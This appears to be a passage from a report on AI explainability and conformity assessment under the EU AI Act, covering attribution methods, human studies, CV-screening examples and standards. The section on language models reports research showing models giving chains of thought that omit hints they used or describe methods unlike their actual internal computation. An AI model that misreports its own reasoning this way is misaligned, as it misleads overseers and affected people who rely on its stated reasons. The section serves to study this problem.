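Some of this disagreement is to be expected. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many methods calculate different quantities. Disagreement indicates a fault only if the methods calculate the same quantity and use the same baseline. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it doesn't help an applicant who receives one list of reasons and doesn't know what the method behind it calculated.

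The explanation also depends on the choice of model. Thackshanaramana compared the SHAP explanations of different models that had made identical predictions. Across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons, the rankings of the features differed substantially (a correlation below 0.5) in 35.4 per cent of cases. In one illustration, the explanation for a tree-based model attributes a defendant's high risk mainly to prior convictions, while the explanation for a logistic regression attributes it mainly to age. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model, since two models can reach the same result in different ways. A provider's choice of model therefore also determines, perhaps without the provider knowing it, which reason the defendant is given.

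Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier properly on a breast cancer dataset, to 96 per cent accuracy, and trained another of the same type on random labels, so that it had nothing real to learn. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, so a sensible-looking explanation is weak evidence that a model works.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Deployers need explanations largely so that their staff can notice when the system is wrong. The experiments on this are mostly discouraging.

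*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan et al., 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Everyone received the same predictions, but only some could see how the model calculated them. People who saw a simple formula with two factors were best at guessing what the model would predict. However, people who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting it when it badly overpriced unusual flats, such as those with more bathrooms than bedrooms. In the last experiment, the researchers told some participants which flats were unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared. Reading the formula probably distracted people from noticing that a flat was unusual.

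Professionals can also miss a model's errors, even when they are shown an explanation. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with the help of chest X-rays. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with a heatmap of the areas the model relied on. Deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, cut accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps did not help clinicians recover the loss, even though they plainly highlighted irrelevant features such as bone density.

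In a newer experiment, radiologists were more accurate when GPT-4 explained its reasoning, but the improvement seems to owe more to better advice than to better detection of bad advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who received GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received the diagnosis with little or no explanation. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80 per cent of cases against 75). When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, although this also removed cases where the advice could have mattered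 most. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about 30 per cent of the time whether or not they saw the reasoning.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows a similar pattern. Explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but did not significantly change the share who overrode wrong advice (40.0 per cent without explanations, 37.7 per cent with them). Inexperienced users may be especially easy to mislead. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations led people without AI experience to accept a wrong suggestion 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for people with experience.

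Results also vary between specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that explanations improved the accuracy of 76 dermatologists by 2.8 percentage points beyond what AI alone achieved. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a gain of 0.8 points for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, which was not statistically significant.

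*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 74 studies, found that explanations made no difference on average to how well people and AI performed together. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same studies and found that this may be because most participants never learned whether their answers were right. In studies that gave explanations but no feedback of this kind, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (an effect size of −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (0.3), though the uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else may explain the difference.

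If explanations need feedback to be useful, hiring is a poor setting for them. A recruiter may learn within a year that a new employee was a bad choice, but rarely learns that a rejected applicant would have been a good one.

### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

A developer trying to fix a model can run several explanation methods, compare the results and investigate anything odd. Ambiguity in the explanations is tolerable, perhaps useful, because everybody involved wants a better model. Bordt and colleagues argue that the law mostly deals with a different situation, in which someone asks for an explanation after being refused something, and the company that must provide it would prefer that they not contest the decision.

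The company chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and the reference population, all of which affect the resulting explanation. A complex model has no "true" explanation to compare it with. The company can therefore choose the explanation that is hardest to challenge, without saying anything false. Companies can also manipulate explanations outright.

Bordt and colleagues add that checking the explanations is largely pointless. To check them, an examiner must be able to run cases through the system and see the results, but an examiner who can do that can test directly whether the system treats women worse than men, without the company's explanations. Even access to the code and the data would not settle which of two plausible explanations is correct.

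The argument is convincing for an examiner looking for discrimination. It works less well for the applicant, who cannot run the tool herself and wants to know about her own case. The provider would also have less freedom if it had to choose its method and reference population, and publish the choice, before seeing any cases. It could no longer pick a convenient explanation for each complaint, though it could still choose a method that is convenient in general.

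Bordt and colleagues are stricter. They think companies should use readable models if a law demands explanations in this adversarial setting. They also think a lawmaker who allows opaque models has to accept that the company will have some discretion over which reasons it gives.

### Can a language model explain itself?

Language models can screen CVs and give reasons in fluent prose. Many also write out step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, but this reasoning may not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision.

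*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for trusting a model's chain of thought. Each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the text must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. A common way to test for missing causes is to add a hint to the question, such as "the answer is C", and see whether the model changes its answer to C and whether it mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which the paper cites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. In the other cases, the models gave other reasons for the answer. In a hiring tool, the name of a university or a remark from the recruiter might act as the hint.

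These models date from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the newest ones. Barez and colleagues also cite other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research finding that chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to get the answer right. It also cites evidence that models often continue to "reason" long after they have settled on an answer. Chains of thought are probably less reliable for CV screening, since a model can form an overall verdict on a CV without a long calculation.

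Interpretability research provides a more direct check because it examines what happens inside the model. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the model estimated the sum from something like a memorised table ("a number near 36 plus a number near 60"), while other parts did more exact addition. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues describe another example, in which a trigonometry question included the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but internal analysis showed that it had started from the hint and worked backwards.

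Researchers can sometimes show that the stated reason for a single answer is false. Showing that a list of reasons for rejecting a job applicant is true and complete is much harder. A researcher might find that a model represents an applicant's sex internally, but *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) explains that this would not prove the representation affected the recommendation. To prove that, the researcher would have to alter the representation and see whether the recommendation changed. The paper proposes a tool that would let recruiters and auditors do this for hiring decisions, but the tool is still speculative. A provider that says today that it found the reason for one rejection by looking inside its language model is probably claiming too much.

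Many AI researchers themselves trust chains of thought too much. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that 21.7 per cent relied on the chains as explanations for a central claim. Among medical papers, 14 out of 35 did.

### What can an assessor verify?

An assessor cannot certify that an explanation of an opaque model is the only correct one, but can check several narrower claims.

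The simplest check is whether the documentation is complete enough for somebody else to repeat the explanation. It needs to identify the model version, the explanation method and its settings, the reference population and any data preprocessing. Without the reference population, nobody could tell which column of the hiring table above an explanation came from.

The assessor next tests **reproducibility** by running a stored case again and comparing both the decision and the explanation with the originals. If the method involves chance, the assessor should repeat it with different random draws, because the same draw will always give the same answer. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs. Language models can also vary from run to run, but a setting that minimises randomness helps. *Small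 Changes, Big Impact* (2026) used such a setting to test language models on anonymised CVs and found very little variation.

An assessor can also test the **stability** of explanations by changing something that should not matter. Patel replaced people's exact ages with age bands and kept the same type of model. For 45 to 94 per cent of people, depending on the set-up, the SHAP values changed considerably although the decision did not. But the order of the features hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same. Telling applicants the three main reasons for a decision is therefore more defensible than telling them that age accounted for 23 per cent of it. In *TRACE*, Pathak (2026) proposes scoring explanations partly on whether SHAP and LIME agree and whether similar cases get similar explanations over time. A low score would be a useful warning, but a high score would be weaker evidence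 because a consistent explanation can still be wrong.

The most informative check is to change the system's inputs and see how its outputs change. A CV-screening tool that Amazon abandoned marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). An assessor could detect this by deleting the word and comparing the scores. The same technique can test a system's stated reason for a decision. *Position* (2026) describes a version for language models, in which the tester changes the factor given as decisive in the model's explanation and checks whether the answer changes accordingly.

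The employer might say that the CV tool ranked the applicant 212th because she lacked management experience. To test this, the assessor adds three years of it to her CV and ranks her again alongside the same 399 competitors. If she is still about 212th, the explanation is almost certainly wrong. If she rises to 20th, her lack of experience did count against her, but something else may have too. The assessor then closes the employment gap in her original CV and ranks her again. If that also puts her in the top 30, the employer has left out a reason that she might have wanted to contest.

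## How does conformity assessment before release work?

Before releasing a high-risk AI system, a provider must gather evidence that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider then assesses that evidence itself or has a notified body do so. The Act leaves the choice of tests largely to the provider. For example, it does not require anyone to test a CV-ranking system by adding three years of experience to a CV and ranking it again.

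No provider has to do any of this yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets two starting dates. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, which Annex III of the Act lists, must comply from 2 December 2027. Systems that are high-risk because of their role in a product covered by the laws in Annex I must comply from 2 August 2028.

Release can mean first supplying a system in the EU or putting it into service. According to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, putting into service includes a company's own use. An employer that builds a CV-ranking tool for its own recruiters is therefore a provider and must follow the same steps as a company that sells one.

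### Is the tool high-risk?

Annex III includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. The CV tool doesn't qualify, even though a recruiter makes the decision, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their likely job performance is profiling. A program that only converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify.

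The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies. It must write down its reasoning before release, show it to authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments removed the provider's short summary of its grounds from the database entry, so the public will see less of the reasoning than it would have under the original Act. A rejected applicant could find out that a provider considers its tool exempt, and under which condition, but not why.

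### What evidence must the provider produce?

The *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025), from the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, turns the requirements into questions for the provider. The first is whether it has a risk management system. Under Article 9, the provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. The CV tool, for example, could mark down gaps in employment and so disadvantage women who have taken maternity leave. Recruiters might also treat a score of 71 as meaningfully better than a 68.

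The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds that it has set in advance. Suppose it decides that women must reach the top 30 at a rate at least 90 per cent of that for men. In its test, 8 per cent of men and 7 per cent of women reach the top 30, a ratio of 87.5 per cent, so the tool fails and the provider has to change it. It would have passed with a threshold of 80 per cent. The Act requires the thresholds to suit the system's purpose but gives no figures, so an assessor should look at how the provider chose the threshold as well as the result. The provider holds this evidence, and authorities can request it.

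The provider must also record where the training CVs came from, how it cleaned and labelled them, what it assumed they measure and what biases it looked for. To find out whether the tool disadvantages ethnic minorities, it may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law normally protects strictly. The European Union's amending regulation allows providers to use such data in exceptional cases, if synthetic or anonymised data would not be good enough. The provider must not share the data with other parties, and must delete them when it has corrected the bias or when their retention period ends, whichever comes first. These safeguards are sensible, but because of them a later examiner may be unable to repeat the test and have to rely on the provider's record of it.

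All this goes into the technical documentation, whose contents Annex IV prescribes. The most useful part for understanding the tool's decisions is probably the description of what the system optimises for and how much its different parameters matter. The provider of the CV tool might write that it predicts whether experienced recruiters would have shortlisted a CV, and that recent job titles influence the score most. An authority could see from this that the tool might copy the recruiters' prejudices. Annex IV also requires accuracy figures for the specific groups on whom deployers will use the system, signed and dated test reports, and an assessment of the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output.

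Annex IV does not specifically require the provider to test whether the tool's explanations are faithful. If the tool gives reasons for its scores, a careful provider would document the method in enough detail for somebody else to repeat it, but a less careful one could describe the feature in a paragraph. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after release. Authorities can demand it, and so can a notified body if the procedure involves one, but the employer and the applicant have no right to see it.

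Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. Many of them will also build their tools on another company's language model and know little about how it works. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply, so the quality of the provider's evidence will depend partly on what its supplier agrees to share. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaching this requirement. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

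Documentation describes the system in general, whereas logs record what it did on a particular occasion. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can later trace risks and monitor how the system works. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The provider of the CV tool has to work out what to record. Somebody can rerun the applicant's case and test the employer's explanation if the log holds the model version, the CV as the software read it and her score, but not if it holds only the time the ranking finished.

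The provider or the employer, whichever controls the logs, must keep them for at least six months, and authorities can ask for them. Six months is short compared with the more than seven years that the SCHUFA applicant waited for a judgment. Other laws may require longer storage, and a provider that expects disputes has good reason to keep the logs longer even if no law requires it.

The employer learns about the system mainly from the instructions for use, which must cover how to interpret the scores and how accurate they are.

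The provider also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written policies and procedures covering design, testing, data management, incident reporting and staff responsibilities. This is evidence more about the company than about the tool. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that it is still essential, because a single inspection of a black-box or continuously learning system is inconclusive. They say an assessor also needs to know how the company deals with changes in behaviour and unforeseen events. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors, but write in a personal capacity. Their argument is convincing for later faults. A quality management system is less helpful to the applicant ranked 212th, because a company can follow excellent procedures and still give her the wrong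 reason.

### The assessment, the declaration and the CE marking

The provider of the CV tool now carries out internal control, checking its own quality management, documentation and monitoring plans. Annex VI does not require new tests, a separate report or an examiner who had no part in building the tool. A conscientious provider might ask another team to challenge the results. But one employee could also do the whole assessment by reading a file that a colleague wrote, which would probably catch missing documents more often than badly designed tests.

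The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking sole responsibility for the statement that the tool meets the Act's requirements. If the tool processes personal data, as any CV tool does, the declaration must also state that the tool complies with EU data protection law. The provider keeps the declaration for ten years and gives it to authorities on request. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

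The provider then adds the CE marking, which also appears on products such as toys and kettles. Software can carry it digitally, for instance on a screen that users can easily reach. On the CV tool, the marking means that the provider declares the tool compliant, without outside confirmation. If a notified body took part in the procedure, its identification number must follow the letters, so a buyer can tell whether one was involved.

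Finally, the provider registers itself and the tool in the EU database. The entry includes a short description of the information the tool uses and its operating logic, along with copies of the declaration and the instructions for use. This is the first evidence the rejected applicant can read without having to ask for it. She might learn from it that the tool handles unusual page layouts badly, which she could raise with the employer, but she couldn't learn whether this happened to her own CV.

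Database entries for AI systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. Providers of AI for critical infrastructure register at national level instead.

### Which systems need an outside assessor?

Article 43 of the Act assigns each type of high-risk system to a procedure.

| Type of system | Procedure | Notified body before release? | Duties start |
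|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (including hiring, education and credit scoring) | Internal control (Annex VI) | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, if the provider applies harmonised standards or common specifications in full | Provider chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | Only if the provider chooses Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
| Other high-risk biometric systems | Annex VII | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
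| AI in products under Annex I, Section A (such as medical devices, toys and lifts) | The product law's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added | Depends on the product law | 2 August 2028 |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. Applying only part of a standard does not entitle a provider to use internal control. If neither standards nor common specifications exist for the Act's requirements in December 2027, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

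The CV tool's route could change, because the European Commission can extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to hiring and the other uses in points 2 to 8. When deciding whether to do so, it must consider how well internal control protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

AI that is a safety component of a product under Annex I, or is itself the product, is high-risk if the product law requires an outside assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards assess its own product. According to Recital 20 of the European Union's amending regulation, the manufacturer keeps that option when the product contains high-risk AI, although some commentary concludes that every such product must go to a notified body. The amended Article 43 also requires the manufacturer to have applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering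 all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

This settles a question that Jacobs and colleagues raised about products such as toys and some boats. Read literally, the original Act seemed to exclude these products from the high-risk category, because their makers could avoid an outside assessment by following standards. Jacobs and colleagues argued that this reading could not be right, because it would make the rule about applying AI standards as well pointless. The amended text supports them, because it assumes that a product can contain high-risk AI and still go through self-assessment.

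They also objected that many product laws provide for examining the product but not the manufacturer's quality management. A procedure designed to catch faults in physical production might miss an AI system that becomes more biased over time. The Commission's first proposal for the amendments would have made the quality management check compulsory but dropped the AI Act's rules on examining documentation and testing. Jacobs and colleagues warned that assessors could then have approved some products without examining the AI itself. The final text keeps those rules and adds the quality management check, which largely answers both objections.

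Jacobs and colleagues also call the Act's treatment of custom-made medical devices a failure of legislative design, and that objection still stands. EU law exempts most of these devices from outside assessment, even in risk classes that would normally require it. AI in an exempt device is therefore not high-risk under Article 6(1), however dangerous an error might be, so the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply to it on that ground.

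The amendments moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which also covers cars and aircraft. Sector laws apply to these products instead of the AI Act's procedure. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### What can a notified body ask for, test and refuse?

Suppose a company wants to sell shopping centres a system that recognises banned customers on camera. If the use is otherwise lawful and no harmonised standards cover the system, the company applies under Annex VII to a notified body of its choice. It submits the technical documentation and a description of its quality management system, and declares that it has not filed the same application with another body.

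The notified body first decides whether the quality management system meets the Act's requirements, and gives its reasons. It then examines the face-recognition system's documentation. The European Commission's text of Annex VII gives the body full access to the training, validation and testing data where this is relevant and necessary, through a remote connection if appropriate. The body could check, for example, whether the test photographs included enough older people or people with darker skin.

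The body can also demand more evidence or tests. For example, if the company tested its system only on well-lit portraits, the body can require a test on blurred images from ceiling cameras. If the body is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. This scrutiny is the biggest practical difference from internal control, in which nobody outside the company questions its choice of tests.

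The body can access the model itself, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity and made a reasoned request. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply. For most checks, the restriction on access is probably less serious than it looks, because an assessor can change the inputs and watch the outputs without seeing the parameters. But it would hinder an assessor who wanted to use interpretability methods.

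If the system conforms, the notified body issues a certificate, which may carry conditions. If it doesn't, the body must refuse the certificate and give the company detailed reasons. A company that fails because of its training data has to retrain the system before it can apply again. Notified bodies must tell one another about refusals, which makes it harder for a company to take a rejected system quietly to a more lenient assessor. The public can at most see the certificate in the EU database.

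The certificate covers the Act's requirements for the system, including the requirement that deployers be able to interpret its output, but not the explanation that a deployer owes to a particular person under Article 86. If the system wrongly identifies a shopper as a shoplifter, the notified body will not have checked the explanation the shopping centre gives him.

In exceptional cases, an authority can allow a system onto the market before its assessment is complete, for reasons such as public security or protecting life and health.

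### How many notified bodies are there?

There is no reliable figure for how many notified bodies EU countries have designated under the AI Act so far, but the process appears to have started slowly. When the European Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, it listed delays in designating national authorities and conformity assessment bodies among the problems that threatened the Act's timetable. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*, an undated trade press report, describes an earlier delay, when some countries were late in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies. The amending regulation cites delays in setting up national assessment arrangements as one reason for the postponement.

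Designation takes time because the assessment body must itself be assessed. A national authority verifies the body's competence and independence, then notifies the Commission and the other member states. *Notification*, a page by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator for networks and AI, explains that only bodies that have completed this process may carry out assessments under the Act.

The designation also covers only particular kinds of AI. The amendments introduced a list of codes for these, with separate codes for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Other codes cover the underlying technology, such as systems that process images or text, generative AI and AI agents. The maker of the face-recognition system would need a body competent in both remote identification and image processing. The total number of bodies would therefore be a poor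 measure of capacity without a count of how many could assess each kind of system.

The EU can use bodies that already assess products such as medical devices and lifts. The amended Article 43 allows them to assess high-risk AI in those products if their existing designation included a check of certain independence and competence requirements. The preamble describes this as an 18-month arrangement from 27 July 2026, and the article requires the bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. That deadline is six months before the duties for products begin, so the arrangement mostly gives the bodies time to obtain their designation. The article sets no end date for the interim power, so the authority of a body whose application is still pending in August 2028 could be disputed.

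The Commission, through its AI Office, will be responsible for some assessments before release. These cover systems built on a general-purpose AI model by the company that made the model, or by another company in the same corporate group, with exceptions such as AI in regulated products. They also cover systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. In both cases, the Commission is responsible only if the system is high-risk and Article 43 requires an outside assessment, which in practice will mostly mean biometric systems. The AI Office would supervise a CV tool from a company that also makes the underlying model, but the tool would still go through internal control.

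The European Union's regulation requires the Commission to entrust testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and which the provider pays directly. The Commission can withdraw the task from a body that performs it badly.

### What happens after release?

A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for a system in Annex III and up to five years for AI in a product. The body can renew the certificate after a reassessment, and can suspend, restrict or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements. While the certificate is valid, the body periodically audits the company's quality management. It may also visit the premises where the company develops and tests the system, and run further tests on the system.

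The CV tool has no certificate, and its provider's declaration has no expiry date. Jacobs and colleagues point out that internal control involves only a one-time assessment of quality management, without the ongoing surveillance a notified body would carry out. The provider must still monitor the tool, and authorities can investigate it, but no outside inspections are scheduled.

Monitoring follows a plan in the technical documentation. The original Act would have made a template for this plan compulsory, but the amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027, three months before the duty starts. The provider of the CV tool could collect selection rates for men and women, the number of times recruiters override the ranking, and applicants' complaints. Employers hold most of this information, so the provider will have little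 to analyse unless it arranges to receive it.

The provider must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure and, according to the definition in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A tool that unlawfully ranked women below equally qualified men would meet this definition. The provider must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for the most widespread harms. These deadlines work better for accidents than for discrimination, because a hospital notices when a patient dies, but nobody can tell that a ranking is biased until somebody compares the results for different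 groups.

Changes to the system can require a new assessment. Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider decided in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications, even if the system continues to learn after release.

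The provider of the CV tool could, for example, plan to retrain it every month on new CVs, using the same type of model and the same test for differences between men and women. Retraining within those limits would need no new assessment. An unplanned replacement of the underlying language model would need one if it affected compliance. Using the tool to choose staff for promotion would also need one, because the purpose would be new. If the employer made that change on its own initiative, it would become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

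An update is harder to classify if it leaves accuracy and selection rates unchanged but alters the reasons that applicants receive. Whether this affects compliance is debatable, since the Act requires deployers to be able to interpret the output but does not say that the reasons must stay the same. The provider settles such questions alone under internal control, but under Annex VII it must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether a new assessment is necessary.

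The requirements generally apply to systems released before the starting dates only if their design later changes significantly. According to the preamble to the European Union's regulation, one lawful sale before the date covers later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A CV tool that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without any conformity assessment. This gives providers a reason to release early and then avoid major improvements, although few software companies can leave a product unchanged for long. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

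## What standards is transparency assessed against?

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The Act gives no measure of how much transparency is enough, so an assessor cannot pass or fail a system on this wording alone. For example, the provider of the CV tool could reasonably consider a two-page guide to the scores sufficient, while an authority could reasonably expect a reason for every score and proof that the reasons are correct.

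The EU leaves such details to harmonised standards. Those for AI are the responsibility of CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts.

### How a standard gets legal effect

The European Commission described the standard-setting process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sends the standards organisations a formal request, and JTC 21 writes a draft that anyone can comment on during a public enquiry. The Commission then reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

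Only the citation gives the standard legal effect. Once the standard is cited, authorities must presume that a system that follows it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. Under this "presumption of conformity", an authority can still challenge the system, but it has to show what is wrong with it, and the provider doesn't have to prove from scratch that its approach was good enough.

In its request to the standards organisations, the European Commission limits the presumption to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". If a cited standard required providers to publish error rates for each common CV layout, a provider that did so could presume that it had disclosed enough about layouts, but not that the reasons the tool gave for its scores were faithful.

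Providers may ignore a standard and meet the Act's requirements in their own way, but few are likely to. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) cites the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who observes that companies usually follow the standard because their own solution would cost more and be harder to administer.

The Commission judges draft standards against a checklist. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. These requirements are hard for a transparency standard to meet, because the explanation method LIME can give different reasons for the same score on two runs. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the AI drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the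 scope of individual standards and how the standards fitted together.

### Which standards exist?

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 | Presumption of conformity with Article 13? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July, cited on 14 October | No |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, publication forecast for May 2027 | No |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft | No |
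| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development | No |
| EN ISO/IEC 12792 | Types of transparency information | Published in November 2025, not cited | No |

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

EN 18286 is the only standard that the Commission has cited for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. The Commission cited it in October, which some accounts give as the publication date, through an implementing decision listed in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Commission had considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, instead, but found that it used a different concept of risk and had a different overall objective.

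EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. The Commission's request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, but the Commission also treats Article 17 as a requirement for which a standard can give the presumption. Either way, the standard does little to settle what Article 13 means. A good quality management system could ensure that someone reviews the CV tool's instructions before each release, but the reviewer would still have to decide what the instructions should contain.

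**prEN 18229-1**, CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives the best public view of what a finished requirement might look like. The draft, which went out for enquiry in May 2026, adds specific obligations in "shall" clauses to the general duty to record events. The provider must first work out how much traceability the system needs by answering questions about the harm it could do, including whether that harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it.

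This is far easier to check than "an appropriate period", because an assessor can compare the provider's answer with the retention setting in the software. But somebody still has to decide whether losing a chance at a job is irreversible. This obligation applies only if the provider of the CV tool says it is. In that case, the Act's minimum of six months will probably be too short, since evidence of bias can take years to build up.

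The draft also defines traceability more narrowly than an applicant might hope. The logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system that ran was the version placed on the market, and that it ran within its intended purpose. A log could probably meet this requirement without holding enough information for anyone to rerun the applicant's case.

Much less is public about **prEN 18229-2**, the draft that matters most for Article 13. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives its scope as "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for transparency" in any sector. **prEN 18229-3** will cover human oversight, which depends on transparency because a recruiter who misunderstands a score can hardly correct it.

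**EN ISO/IEC 12792** (CEN-CENELEC, *Information technology*, 2025) classifies the information that people might want about an AI system into four levels: the system's context, the system as a whole, the model and the datasets. The system-level headings include intended purposes, functional limitations and uses that the provider rules out. The provider of the CV tool could write under "functional limitations" that the tool misreads CVs with two columns, and an employer comparing several tools would know where to find this. However, the standard is a vocabulary and does not set a limit on how many CVs a tool may misread.

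### The missed deadlines

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC missed it. A revised request in June 2025 moved the deadline to August, and they missed that too. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. According to the briefing, every requested standard except EN 18286 was still in development in October.

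The new timetable is also tight. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If the logging standard comes out at the end of May 2027, as forecast, and the Commission takes as long to cite it, the citation will be published around the start of September. Providers of hiring tools would then have three months to adapt before their duties begin. The drafts also depend on one another. For example, the logging draft relies on the provider's list of hazardous situations and takes its definitions of harm and hazard from a risk management standard that was still a draft.

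### From a legal phrase to a verdict

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, set out a way to turn the law into checks without waiting for the standards. They sort the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into eleven groups, break each group into smaller requirements and attach checks taken from existing standards, audit manuals and research. Each check is either a control, in which the assessor looks at documents and procedures, or a test of how the system behaves.

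For Article 13, they list eight checks, made up of six controls and two tests. For the controls, an assessor would confirm, for instance, that the provider maintains standardised documentation of the model, discloses the model's limitations and explains technical terms in plain language. One test checks whether the system gives understandable explanations of its outputs, using a recognised technique such as feature attribution, the family of methods that includes SHAP. The other concerns visual tools that highlight the parts of the input that influenced the output.

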